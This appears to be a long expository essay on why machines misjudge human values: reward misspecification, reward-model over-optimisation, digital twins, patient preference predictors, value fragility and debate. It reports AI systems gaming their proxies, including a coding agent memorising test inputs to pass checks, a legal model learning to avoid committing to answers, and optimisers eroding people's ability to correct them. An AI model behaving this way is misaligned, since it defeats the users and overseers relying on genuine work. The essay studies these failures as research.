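$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

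Here $\theta^*$ contains the numbers that define the true reward function, and $\tilde\theta$ contains the machine's estimates of them. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ departs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and $c$ is a constant from the log-concavity condition. Halving $D_{KL}$ halves the limit on the squared error in the reward estimates. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the log-concavity condition can fail even in simple navigation problems.

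The guarantee is also weaker for long-term plans. If the machine misjudges how short-sighted people are, the bound on the behavioural error contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

where the two $\gamma$s are the assumed and actual rates at which people discount the future. With both near 0.9, this factor is about 100, and with both near 0.99 it is about 10,000. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one.

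Hong and colleagues also collected games of *Lunar Lander* from ten real people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed near-perfect play would misread where they were trying to land. As the researchers shifted the machine's model of the player from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these ten people, its estimate of the target improved steadily, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, though the machine had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

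### Why a small average error is no guarantee

An estimate of what people want can be accurate on average and still lead a system to choose something much worse than the best option. Suppose a chatbot can give 10,000 different replies, each worth between 0 and 1 to the user. A reward model scores 9,999 of them perfectly but gives a score of 2 to one worthless reply. Its average error is 0.0002, so it would pass almost any test on randomly chosen replies. If the chatbot gives the highest-scoring of ten random replies, it has a 0.1% chance of giving the worthless one. That chance rises to 10% if it chooses from 1,000 replies, and to 100% if it chooses from all 10,000.

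Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small disagreements between the true and learned reward functions, so nobody can put a limit on the value lost by acting on the learned one without knowing where the system will operate. They therefore measure error in the reward function instead of that loss. Their conclusion is more troubling for ordinary design than Everitt and colleagues' bound on worst-case regret, which treated every reward function as possible, whereas theirs can apply even when the learned reward function is almost right.

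*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes between the largest amount by which a proxy overrates any behaviour, the amount by which it overrates the behaviour that optimisation actually finds, and the largest fall in true performance during optimisation. A single error figure can hide these differences. In the chatbot example, a tester who knew that the largest overrating was 2 would still need to know how many replies the system considers.

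### Objectives that experts tuned by hand

Experts make errors of this kind even in tiny worlds when they write objectives themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its goal was to be free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose only four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

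More than half (53%) chose numbers that failed to express the task. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best plan under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the numbers look like a sensible description of how good each state is. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, whereas one that goes for food risks a run of −1s on its way back.

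According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts set rewards by judging how good it was to be in each state. This is a natural use of intuition, since people often compare situations this way. But a reinforcement learning system adds up rewards over time, and only 30% of participants mentioned this. The experts were right that having water is better than having neither food nor water, but rewarding it became a mistake only when the system added up that reward 200 times.

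Whether a reward function worked also depended on the layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of participants had a reward function that led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. The rewards hadn't changed, but the longer walk made staying at the water more attractive. A designer who tested only the easier layout could have missed this problem.

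Trial and error didn't reliably fix this. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. One participant discarded a version that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted a version that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The study covers only an hour's work on one toy problem. Designers of commercial systems have more time, but they also have many more numbers to choose than the study's four.

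### Pushing a learned score too far

In language models, the proxy is usually a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements on models from the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the results.

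The large model's score first rose and then fell. In one method, a language model writes $n$ replies and keeps whichever the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gain in true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the language model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, much as Maya gains most after three extra hours of exercise and is back where she started after six. Gao and colleagues found this formula using up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully with 60,000.

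Simple random error wouldn't cause this fall. If the proxy were the true score plus ordinary independent noise, replies with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in proxy scores. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors must be of some other kind. Reassuringly, a language model five times larger didn't over-optimise more. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance, which suggests that the danger comes from how far optimisation goes and not simply from the size of the model.

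More labels help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward anyone can gain from $M$ comparisons. If $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible replies, $K$ is how far the developers let the model move from its starting point, and $p$ is the fraction of possible replies that are relevant to a given request, then

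$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Even if every comparison were relevant to every request ($p = 1$), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the data's limit only from about 4.2 to 5.2 times $\sigma$. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the data, because optimising further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. A curve of this shape fitted very closely in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, though these too were labelled by a reward model (with 70 billion parameters) rather than by people.

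Many developers now have a language model grade replies against a written list of criteria, but this can also lead to over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Yang and colleagues suspect that criteria shared across questions, such as "well-organized", make over-optimisation easy, because a model can satisfy them in every answer by opening with a neat bulleted summary. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions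 from 21.5 points to 16.4. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in its grading wouldn't make its score fall while the weaker judge's rose.

Coding agents show the same gap on more practical work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested current agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code's scores were 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

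The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The measure counts both ordinary bugs and attempts to exploit the tests, so many of the failures may just be bugs. More capable models had smaller gaps, perhaps because better programmers find it easier to write a program that really works. This is evidence against the idea that capability always makes a flawed proxy more dangerous. But even the strongest models still had a gap, and longer searches often made the worst cases worse.

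Some systems exploit a proxy without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models placed in small test environments scored well on the visible reward but poorly on safety objectives that the researchers had hidden. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on surface features of good answers learned to avoid committing itself, because the scoring didn't penalize declining to answer. The designers had left out the requirement that a lawyer give an opinion, which any client would have thought obvious.

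### Mistakes nobody can undo

How hard a system optimises is separate from how much harm a mistake can do. A patient may die because a clerk ticked the wrong box on a resuscitation form, even though the clerk wasn't optimising anything. A program that tries a million web page layouts and keeps the one with the most clicks has optimised very hard, but if that layout turns out to be a mistake, the company can restore the old page the next day.

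A simple calculation shows how much accuracy the stakes require. Suppose that acting on a correct judgement gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses $L$, and doing nothing gains 0. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong guess about what someone wants does as much harm as a correct one does good, acting on the guess is worthwhile when it is right slightly more than half the time. If a mistake does 20 times as much harm, the guess must be right more than 95% of the time. Surrogates judge patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time on average. At that accuracy, acting is worthwhile only if a mistake does no more than about twice as much harm as a correct guess does good. A host who serves the wrong drink does very little harm. An irreversible mistake does much more because the harm continues for as long as anyone would have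 minded it.

The risk of an irreversible mistake isn't always a reason to wait, because doing nothing can be just as final. A patient who goes without treatment may die, for example. But when a delay would do little harm, it leaves time to find out what the person wants before doing something that can't be undone.

Many errors stay small only because the person whose values were misjudged can object. Maya would probably tell her assistant to stop at six or seven hours of exercise, so the outcomes in the table's rows below that point would never happen. She might lose this protection if the assistant rearranged a whole year before she looked at her diary, or if it chose among options she never sees, as a news feed does. It might even change what she wants, so that after months alone at the gym she no longer misses her friends and has nothing to complain about.

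Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that optimisation could also remove people's ability to object. People value this ability, and preserving it usually uses some resources. If the designers leave it out of the proxy, it is one of the attributes that optimisation drives to its minimum. Maya's assistant, with no wish to deceive her, might stop sending her a weekly summary because reading it takes time away from exercise. In discussing solutions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly note that correcting a system works only if the system doesn't hinder people's ability to change its objective.

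### Is human value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes the strongest claim about small errors. He argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. In his view, human value has several dimensions, and losing some of them could ruin everything even if the others survived.

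In Maya's week, adding the logarithms of the two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so if either her exercise or her time with friends shrinks towards nothing, the other can't make up for it. If the value of her week were simply $x + y$, every split would be worth 10 and forgetting her friends would not make her week worse. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if nothing else can replace the neglected goods. That seems right for some goods, since few people would give up all their friendships for any amount of exercise, but it is less plausible for every detail of what people value.

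*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has specified them completely, and fragile only while people are still defining them. Suppose the assistant correctly values Maya's exercise and friendships but mistakenly values polished silver in the same way. It would spend a third of the time on each. With only ten hours, the result would be worth 2.41 to Maya, less than what she started with. With 100 hours, she would have 33 hours of each, worth 7.0, compared with 7.8 if nobody polished any silver. Adding an unwanted goal wastes resources, but this is less harmful than leaving out a wanted one, which can destroy nearly all the value.

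A system may produce something people value as a by-product, but only while that is the most efficient way to get something else, and a more powerful system is more likely to find a more efficient way. A critic of the fragility argument replies that something can exist in large quantities without anyone maximising it, as carbon dioxide does today. The critic adds that many apparent values are only means to others, so leaving them off the list might make no difference. This is a fair point about ordinary levels of optimisation, but it is weaker for more powerful systems.

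The argument also applies to people. If optimising hard enough for slightly wrong values ruins the future, then a future optimised for your neighbour's values might be nearly worthless by yours. This could mean that the argument proves too much, or it could equally be a reason not to let anyone, human or machine, optimise that hard. A system whose values included leaving people room to run their own lives would avoid much of the problem, because people could then use their own time to correct its mistakes.

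Many people who reply to Yudkowsky accept that a wrong objective would be disastrous if pursued to the extreme, but deny that a system has to go that far. One option is to optimise mildly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as directions. If designers know the largest possible angle between them, they can calculate when to stop before true reward might start to fall. Stopping there can mean missing real gains if the proxy was better than they feared, and someone still has to estimate the angle. Mild optimisation also needs a good starting point. If Maya already exercises for six hours, even one more hour makes her worse off.

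Another option is to keep correcting the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can benefit from an incomplete proxy by regularly replacing it with one that covers what she then cares about most. If Maya reviews her diary after every extra hour of exercise, she will go from two hours to five and then tell the assistant to stop. If she reviews it only after seven extra hours, she will be at nine, already worse off than when she began. The proof therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. If the robot might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

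Regular correction has limits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. The person correcting the system also has to know what she cares about most and see what has changed. Maya can do this for her own week, but a designer who corrects the system for her is guessing about her values again. Some researchers would also keep the system uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to accept correction.

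Yudkowsky and those who think approximate values are good enough could therefore agree on every number in Maya's table. They differ mainly over whether anyone will still be able to stop the assistant at seven hours. If a system becomes much more capable than the people overseeing it, acts faster than they can react or benefits from avoiding correction, mild optimisation and regular reviews may not last. The experiments can't settle this, because researchers could stop every run whenever they liked.

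The disagreement also changes what designers need from their intuition. If nobody can correct the system later, designers have to think of everything that matters in advance, but a person who makes an omission like leaving out Maya's friends doesn't feel that anything is missing. If people can still correct the system, designers mostly need to notice when things are getting worse. OpenAI's testers noticed this with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and although the company ignored them, it could still withdraw the model later.

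## Can language models and statistical predictors judge people's values better?

Machines already predict what a particular person wants about as well as friends and relatives do, and sometimes better, but much of their accuracy comes from data on what most people want. They can therefore partly help designers who can't trust their own sense of what users value. Language models can predict a person's answers fairly well from a long record of that person's earlier answers, though they tend to understate how much people differ.

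### Jokes and treatment wishes

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a recommender system, a program that predicts someone's ratings from other people's ratings, predicted how people would rate jokes more accurately than their companions did. Humour should favour human judges, because friends spend years learning what makes each other laugh. Cass Sunstein described one of the studies in a column for Valley News (2016). It involved 61 pairs of people, mostly friends or relatives, who had come to a Chicago museum together. Everyone rated 12 jokes, saw their partner's ratings of four, and predicted their partner's ratings of the other eight. The recommender also started from four ratings, but it used ratings from 454 people to predict how someone with those tastes would rate the rest. The visitors predicted fairly well, and the recommender did much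 better. It was also more accurate in the researchers' other comparisons, which involved thousands of people.

The recommender had data on which jokes most people find funny and which jokes appeal to the same people. Suppose nearly everyone rates a pun 2 out of 10. A woman who hasn't seen those ratings may predict that her husband will give it a 6 because he likes puns. A machine that used no information about him would predict a 2 and probably be closer. Predictions based on several hundred strangers' ratings can therefore be more accurate than those based on years of acquaintance, even if they reflect little about the person being judged. Yeomans and colleagues reported that people were still reluctant to rely on the recommender.

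Predicting the most common answer is hard to beat in medicine too. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses. Predicting the most common answer worked as well as asking the surrogates the patients had chosen. Shalowitz and colleagues later took a rule from public surveys that also only equalled surrogates, but they hoped to improve it by adding facts about the patient. They give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia, and who would probably refuse antibiotics if 90% of similar men would.

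In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built predictors of this kind from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. One predictor used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's partner did. The best was right 70.6% of the time, slightly above the 68% average for surrogates in the 2006 review. Always giving the most common answer might do as well, depending on how evenly the participants split over resuscitation.

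GPT-4 did about as well in Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* After seeing a sample of each patient's choices between treatments, the model predicted the others with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% after five sample questions to 64% after ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to be an earlier report on the same project, describes choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. With two options, guessing would be right half the time, so 53% was barely better than chance. The patients in that report were synthetic, with answers derived from those of real patients, and real people may choose less consistently.

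### A predictor of one patient

Some critics object to demographic predictors, even if they are accurate, because they think respecting a patient means deciding on the basis of that patient's own values, not those of people of the same age and religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) tries to meet this objection. It begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions, and whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. It proposes training an existing language model further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, questionnaires and health records, to predict what she would have wanted.

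In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who proposed the idea, reply to their critics. They haven't yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype, so both sides are arguing mostly about what such a system might do. One objection is that a language model can't grasp the patient's reasons, which a relative knows from a shared life. Earp and colleagues answer that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could point to evidence, such as a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he'd never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. The second answer is more persuasive because the family could read the email and judge it themselves.

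The email also supports the opposing case. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient left evidence as clear as the email, a search program could find it and nobody would need a simulation of him. If he left nothing relevant, the model has to fill the gap, probably with what other people want. Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox similarly worried that a personalised model may fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that testing could expose and better training could fix. The dilemma is weaker for patients who left many faint clues but no clear statement, since statistical methods are good at combining such clues.

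The proposers and their critics also disagree about how accurate a predictor has to be. Critics want a large improvement over surrogates, because a personalised system would be expensive to build and would use private data. Earp and colleagues agree that a large improvement would make the strongest case, but think that a predictor only as accurate as surrogates could still help patients who have no relatives and relieve relatives who find the decision distressing. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. But they wanted surrogates to decide how the predictions were used, and worried that the predictions might be biased against minorities or that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

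No one can check a prediction with a patient in a permanent coma. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the answers of healthy people, and of people about to lose the ability to decide. Either comparison would test surrogates and machines by the same standard.

### Digital twins

Researchers call a language model that imitates one particular person a digital twin. They usually give the model an interview or a long list of the person's survey answers, then ask how that person would answer new questions. Since people don't always repeat their own answers, researchers often report

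$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the twin gets right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats later}}$$

A twin scores 1 if it matches a person's answers as often as the person does when answering again. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins built by Park and colleagues scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, when given an interview, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later, a twin scoring 0.86 would get about 69% right. Earp and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as showing an accuracy of "about 85%", which readers could easily mistake for 85 correct answers in 100.

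Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74, or about 59% in this example, so the interview and survey answers together added roughly ten correct answers in every hundred. Park and colleagues' twins did worse at predicting behaviour in economic games, scoring 0.66. All these scores compare the twin with the woman herself, not with her husband, so they don't show whether the twin or the husband predicts her better.

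A larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains answers from more than 2,000 Americans to about 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that basic LLM twins reach 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the benchmark set by people's own consistency. This implies that people's answers matched their earlier ones about 82% of the time. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

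Giving a model more information about someone doesn't always help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, did better with a learned summary of the relevant evidence than with a person's full survey transcript. Its share of exact matches rose from 57% to 62% on one round of answers and from 56% to 63% on another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed language models 20 of a person's own decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, but their predictions of the person's other decisions improved little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of the others correctly when indecision wasn't an option, so the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models didn't use it.

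A twin can also have a low average error without capturing anything specific to the person it models. Suppose 80 people out of 100 answer 3 on a five-point scale, ten answer 1 and ten answer 5. A model that predicts 3 for everyone is off by only 0.4 points on average, but it can't tell these people apart, and it is off by two points for each of the 20 with strong views. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a milder version of this in a study of people's quantitative and intuitive skills. On one scale, people averaged 3.579 and their twins 3.573, but the twins' scores varied less from one person to the next. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting personality from people's writing often stay close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

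For this reason, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) checks both the share of correct answers and whether twins preserve the spread of opinion on each question, each person's pattern of answers, and how people fall into groups.

### People with unusual opinions

Predictors that learn about one person from others should do worst with people who are unlike the rest. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern across 46 datasets of English texts that annotators had rated for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. "Perspectivist" models try to predict each annotator's own rating instead of a single correct label. The researchers tested 15 prediction methods, including simple averages, on ratings they had held back. They measured how unusual an annotator was by the share of other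 annotators who rated the same text differently, averaged over the texts.

The squared prediction error rose with each additional standard deviation of an annotator's disagreement with the others, by 0.025 of the squared length of the scale, or 250 on a 100-point scale. If predictions for a typical annotator miss by about 20 points (400 when squared), predictions for someone who disagreed one standard deviation more would miss by about 25 (650 when squared). Dropping any one family of methods from the analysis made little difference to the result.

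Annotators who had supplied more ratings weren't significantly easier to predict, so someone with rare opinions can't count on being understood better just by answering more questions. However, the study is correlational and didn't test what happens when a person adds or withholds answers. Some annotators who disagreed with others may also have been careless, and no method can predict random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' inconsistent annotators would therefore look unusual and be hard to predict.

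Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't ask chatbots to predict the ratings directly, because early trials cost too much and brought no improvement. Their result may therefore not apply to digital twins, but the twins tend to stay near the average, which suggests a similar bias.

This bias matters because people with unusual wishes have the most to gain from individual prediction. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicts the majority's answer would be wrong about everyone in the other 25%. A relative who is right 75% of the time makes as many mistakes, but those mistakes may be spread across both groups.

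### Values, or intuitions about values?

Language models learn from text in which people describe themselves and each other, and developers then adjust most models using annotators' ratings. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) points out that this text contains stereotypes and social norms. It also cites evidence that models can give less varied responses than people do and inherit culturally skewed norms. A model may therefore learn what people value, what people think others value, or a mixture of both.

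People's estimates of others' views can differ greatly from what those others say they think. A model trained only on American politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts would greatly underestimate support for background checks on gun sales, but one trained on their constituents' own answers would not. Ordinary training text contains both estimates of other people's views and statements of people's own, usually without labels to distinguish them.

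Asking a language model what someone values is, in practice, close to Armstrong's proposal that machines should learn how people interpret one another. If someone asks a chatbot about Leo, who eats cake every evening and says he wishes he hadn't, it will probably reply that he likes cake but cares more about his health. The model has learned the normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, because millions of writers share them. It will also have learned any mistakes that nearly all of those writers make.

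To distinguish knowledge of people's values from knowledge of common intuitions, researchers must compare predictions with those people's own answers, as the twin studies do. Many tests of moral judgement instead score a model against annotators' verdicts about what is acceptable or harmful, which measures its agreement with the annotators rather than how accurately it predicts people's values.

### Is specifying values easier than people feared?

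Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that agreement with ordinary human judgement is already an important achievement. He claims that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. If so, specifying human values is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested.

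Barnett divides the problem of giving an AI human values into two tasks, producing a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would and building an AI that pursues high scores. He argues that MIRI's writers used to present both as hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building but forgets to ask that she get out unharmed. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional picture of AI. GPT-4 generally follows the intention behind such requests, and Barnett takes this as evidence that producing the scoring function is easier than these stories suggested.

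Barnett argues that GPT-4 gives verdicts about human values that people can read and check, so a later version could serve as the scoring function. This is a stronger claim than that GPT-4 contains knowledge of human values, since an AI could have this knowledge and lie about it or stay silent. Barnett accepts that having such a function wouldn't make any AI care about the scores.

Barnett says that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, another MIRI writer, reply that the main difficulty was always making an AI care about what people want, since a system can know exactly what that is and pursue something else. Soares has written that the "lion's share" of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. Barnett answers by citing their earlier work. For example, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model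 of a human "would be no easy task", which is a claim about the scoring function. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

Barnett seems right that they considered both tasks hard, but he also says that their past views matter much less than their present arguments. In the discussion of his essay, others raised the more serious objection that ordinary cases are the wrong test. The harder a system optimises, the more exactly someone has to specify its objective. A language model could judge every familiar outcome as well as people do and still misjudge the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser would find, much as the reward model badly overrated one reply in 10,000.

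Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's essay asked only for the judgements "you would make". This is a good reply about what the essay meant, but the danger remains, because an optimiser that can find outcomes people would misjudge can also exploit a model that judges exactly as people do.

Evidence up to 2026 partly supports both sides. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes about as reliably as humans, and the studies of patients and twins fit that expectation reasonably well. But an AI system could match humans at predicting individuals and still be unreliable. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment, long-term partners correctly predicted only about five of each other's 20 answers without help.

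Developers now also use language models to score other models' answers, which is much the role Barnett described. In the 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues, this worked at first, but then the scores the grading model gave kept rising while those from a stronger grader fell. The grading model was fairly weak, and a better one might have worked for longer. Still, this is the kind of failure Barnett's critics expected, and it happened with everyday medical and science questions.

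The twin studies can't show whether an AI would care about human values. A twin can correctly predict that a woman would refuse a treatment without any concern for her, and a fraud who wanted to manipulate her would find the same prediction useful.

### Scale, novelty and stakes

Better prediction would help most when there are many users, because a small team can't get to know 100 million people but a model can make a separate guess about each one. Suppose 60 of every 100 chatbot users want advice after a bad day and 40 want sympathy. Giving everyone advice disappoints 40 of them, while a model that guesses correctly for 75 disappoints only 25, without a survey. But if the model leans towards the common answer, it might be right about 55 of the 60 who want advice and only 20 of the 40 who want sympathy, which means it would fail one in twelve of the first group and half of the second.

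Prediction helps less with technologies that don't exist yet, because nobody has recorded how people feel about them. A language model might extend known values to new cases, as de Font-Reaulx does when he infers that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. That should work when nearly all of someone's values support the same conclusion. It is much less certain to work for a device that changes what people want. One critic quoted by Earp and colleagues makes a similar point about patients, whose outlook may change through love or a spiritual experience that no earlier record could reveal.

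When the stakes are high, modest gains in accuracy make little difference. Acting on a guess that is right with probability $p$ is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake is less than $p/(1-p)$ times the benefit of a correct guess.

| Accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Largest cost of a mistake at which acting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | Surrogates in the 2006 review | 2.1 |
| 70.6% | The best Swiss resuscitation predictor | 2.4 |
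| 82% | People's own consistency in Twin-2K-500 | 4.6 |
| 95% | Hypothetical | 19 |

The figures in the table come from different questions, so they show only how slowly the acceptable harm from a mistake rises with accuracy. Acting on the Swiss predictor's guess would be justified when a mistake does up to 2.4 times as much harm as a correct guess does good, compared with 2.1 times for a typical surrogate's guess. If a mistake would do ten times as much harm, neither would be accurate enough, nor would a twin that matched people's answers as often as they match their own when asked again.

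## What can designers do besides trusting their own sense of what people want?

Designers can ask the people concerned, build systems that stay uncertain about what those people want, give systems narrower jobs, or aim for what people would want after reflection. All four reduce guesswork, and they matter most when even a good prediction isn't accurate enough to act on. But each still requires someone to make an intuitive judgement.

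### Asking, and arguing about the answer

In the study of long-term couples, asking worked much better than imagining. How designers ask also matters, because people often answer before they have thought of everything relevant. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suspect that "Do you prefer A or B?" draws less accurate answers than the same question with an argument attached. They propose a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers. A person reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. They hope the best way to win will be to give true and useful answers.

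"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali wins. The user might never have thought about the passport. Because people can often follow an argument they couldn't have come up with, debate could help with unfamiliar questions, where unaided intuition is weak.

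Debate could also make people's judgement worse. A judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed will reward systems that confirm them. Irving and Askell guess that debate corrects the errors of judges above some level of ability and magnifies the errors of those below it. To find out which group people fall into, they proposed experiments with humans as both the debaters and the judge, since AI systems in 2019 couldn't hold such debates. In informal trials, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only one pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But when experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present sided with the liar, because she had misunderstood the question and the honest expert didn't realise. In a second debate, they fixed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

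The experimenters knew the right answers in these trials, but nobody can look up the right answer to a question about values. This makes it much harder to tell whether the winning argument helped the judge see what she wants or only persuaded her, and the final verdict is still her intuitive judgement.

### Exploring other readings of a request

The "conceptual multiverse" built by Ye and colleagues shows people alternatives instead of arguments. A language model sets out the decisions behind many possible answers as a branching tree that a person can explore. If a landlord asks how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease, the first decision is whether he wants the lawful procedure, is planning an illegal eviction, or is just venting. Later decisions cover what could go wrong and whether the assistant should help, refuse or suggest something else. The trees for requests of this kind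 contained 394 answers on average.

Five computer science graduate students each chose a contentious request, ranked four ready-made answers to it, and wrote a specification of the ideal answer and what an assistant must get right. They then spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised their specifications. All five changed something, and two changed their ideal answer. One of these two had wanted an assistant to answer a question about skin-whitening products by saying they promote a harmful beauty standard. After exploring the tree, this student preferred that it explain the history and the market, then ask what the user wanted to know. Another student still wanted the assistant to refuse to help someone cheat in an exam, but added that it should ask why and offer to help them do well honestly.

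The study shows that people with existing views on AI alignment can overlook considerations that they accept as soon as they see them, but a sample of five is too small to show how often this happens. If two in five changed their ideal answer, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Everyone ranked answers first and explored the tree second, so some might have made the same changes after another 35 minutes with pen and paper. The study also didn't test whether the revised specifications would better serve the people who send such requests.

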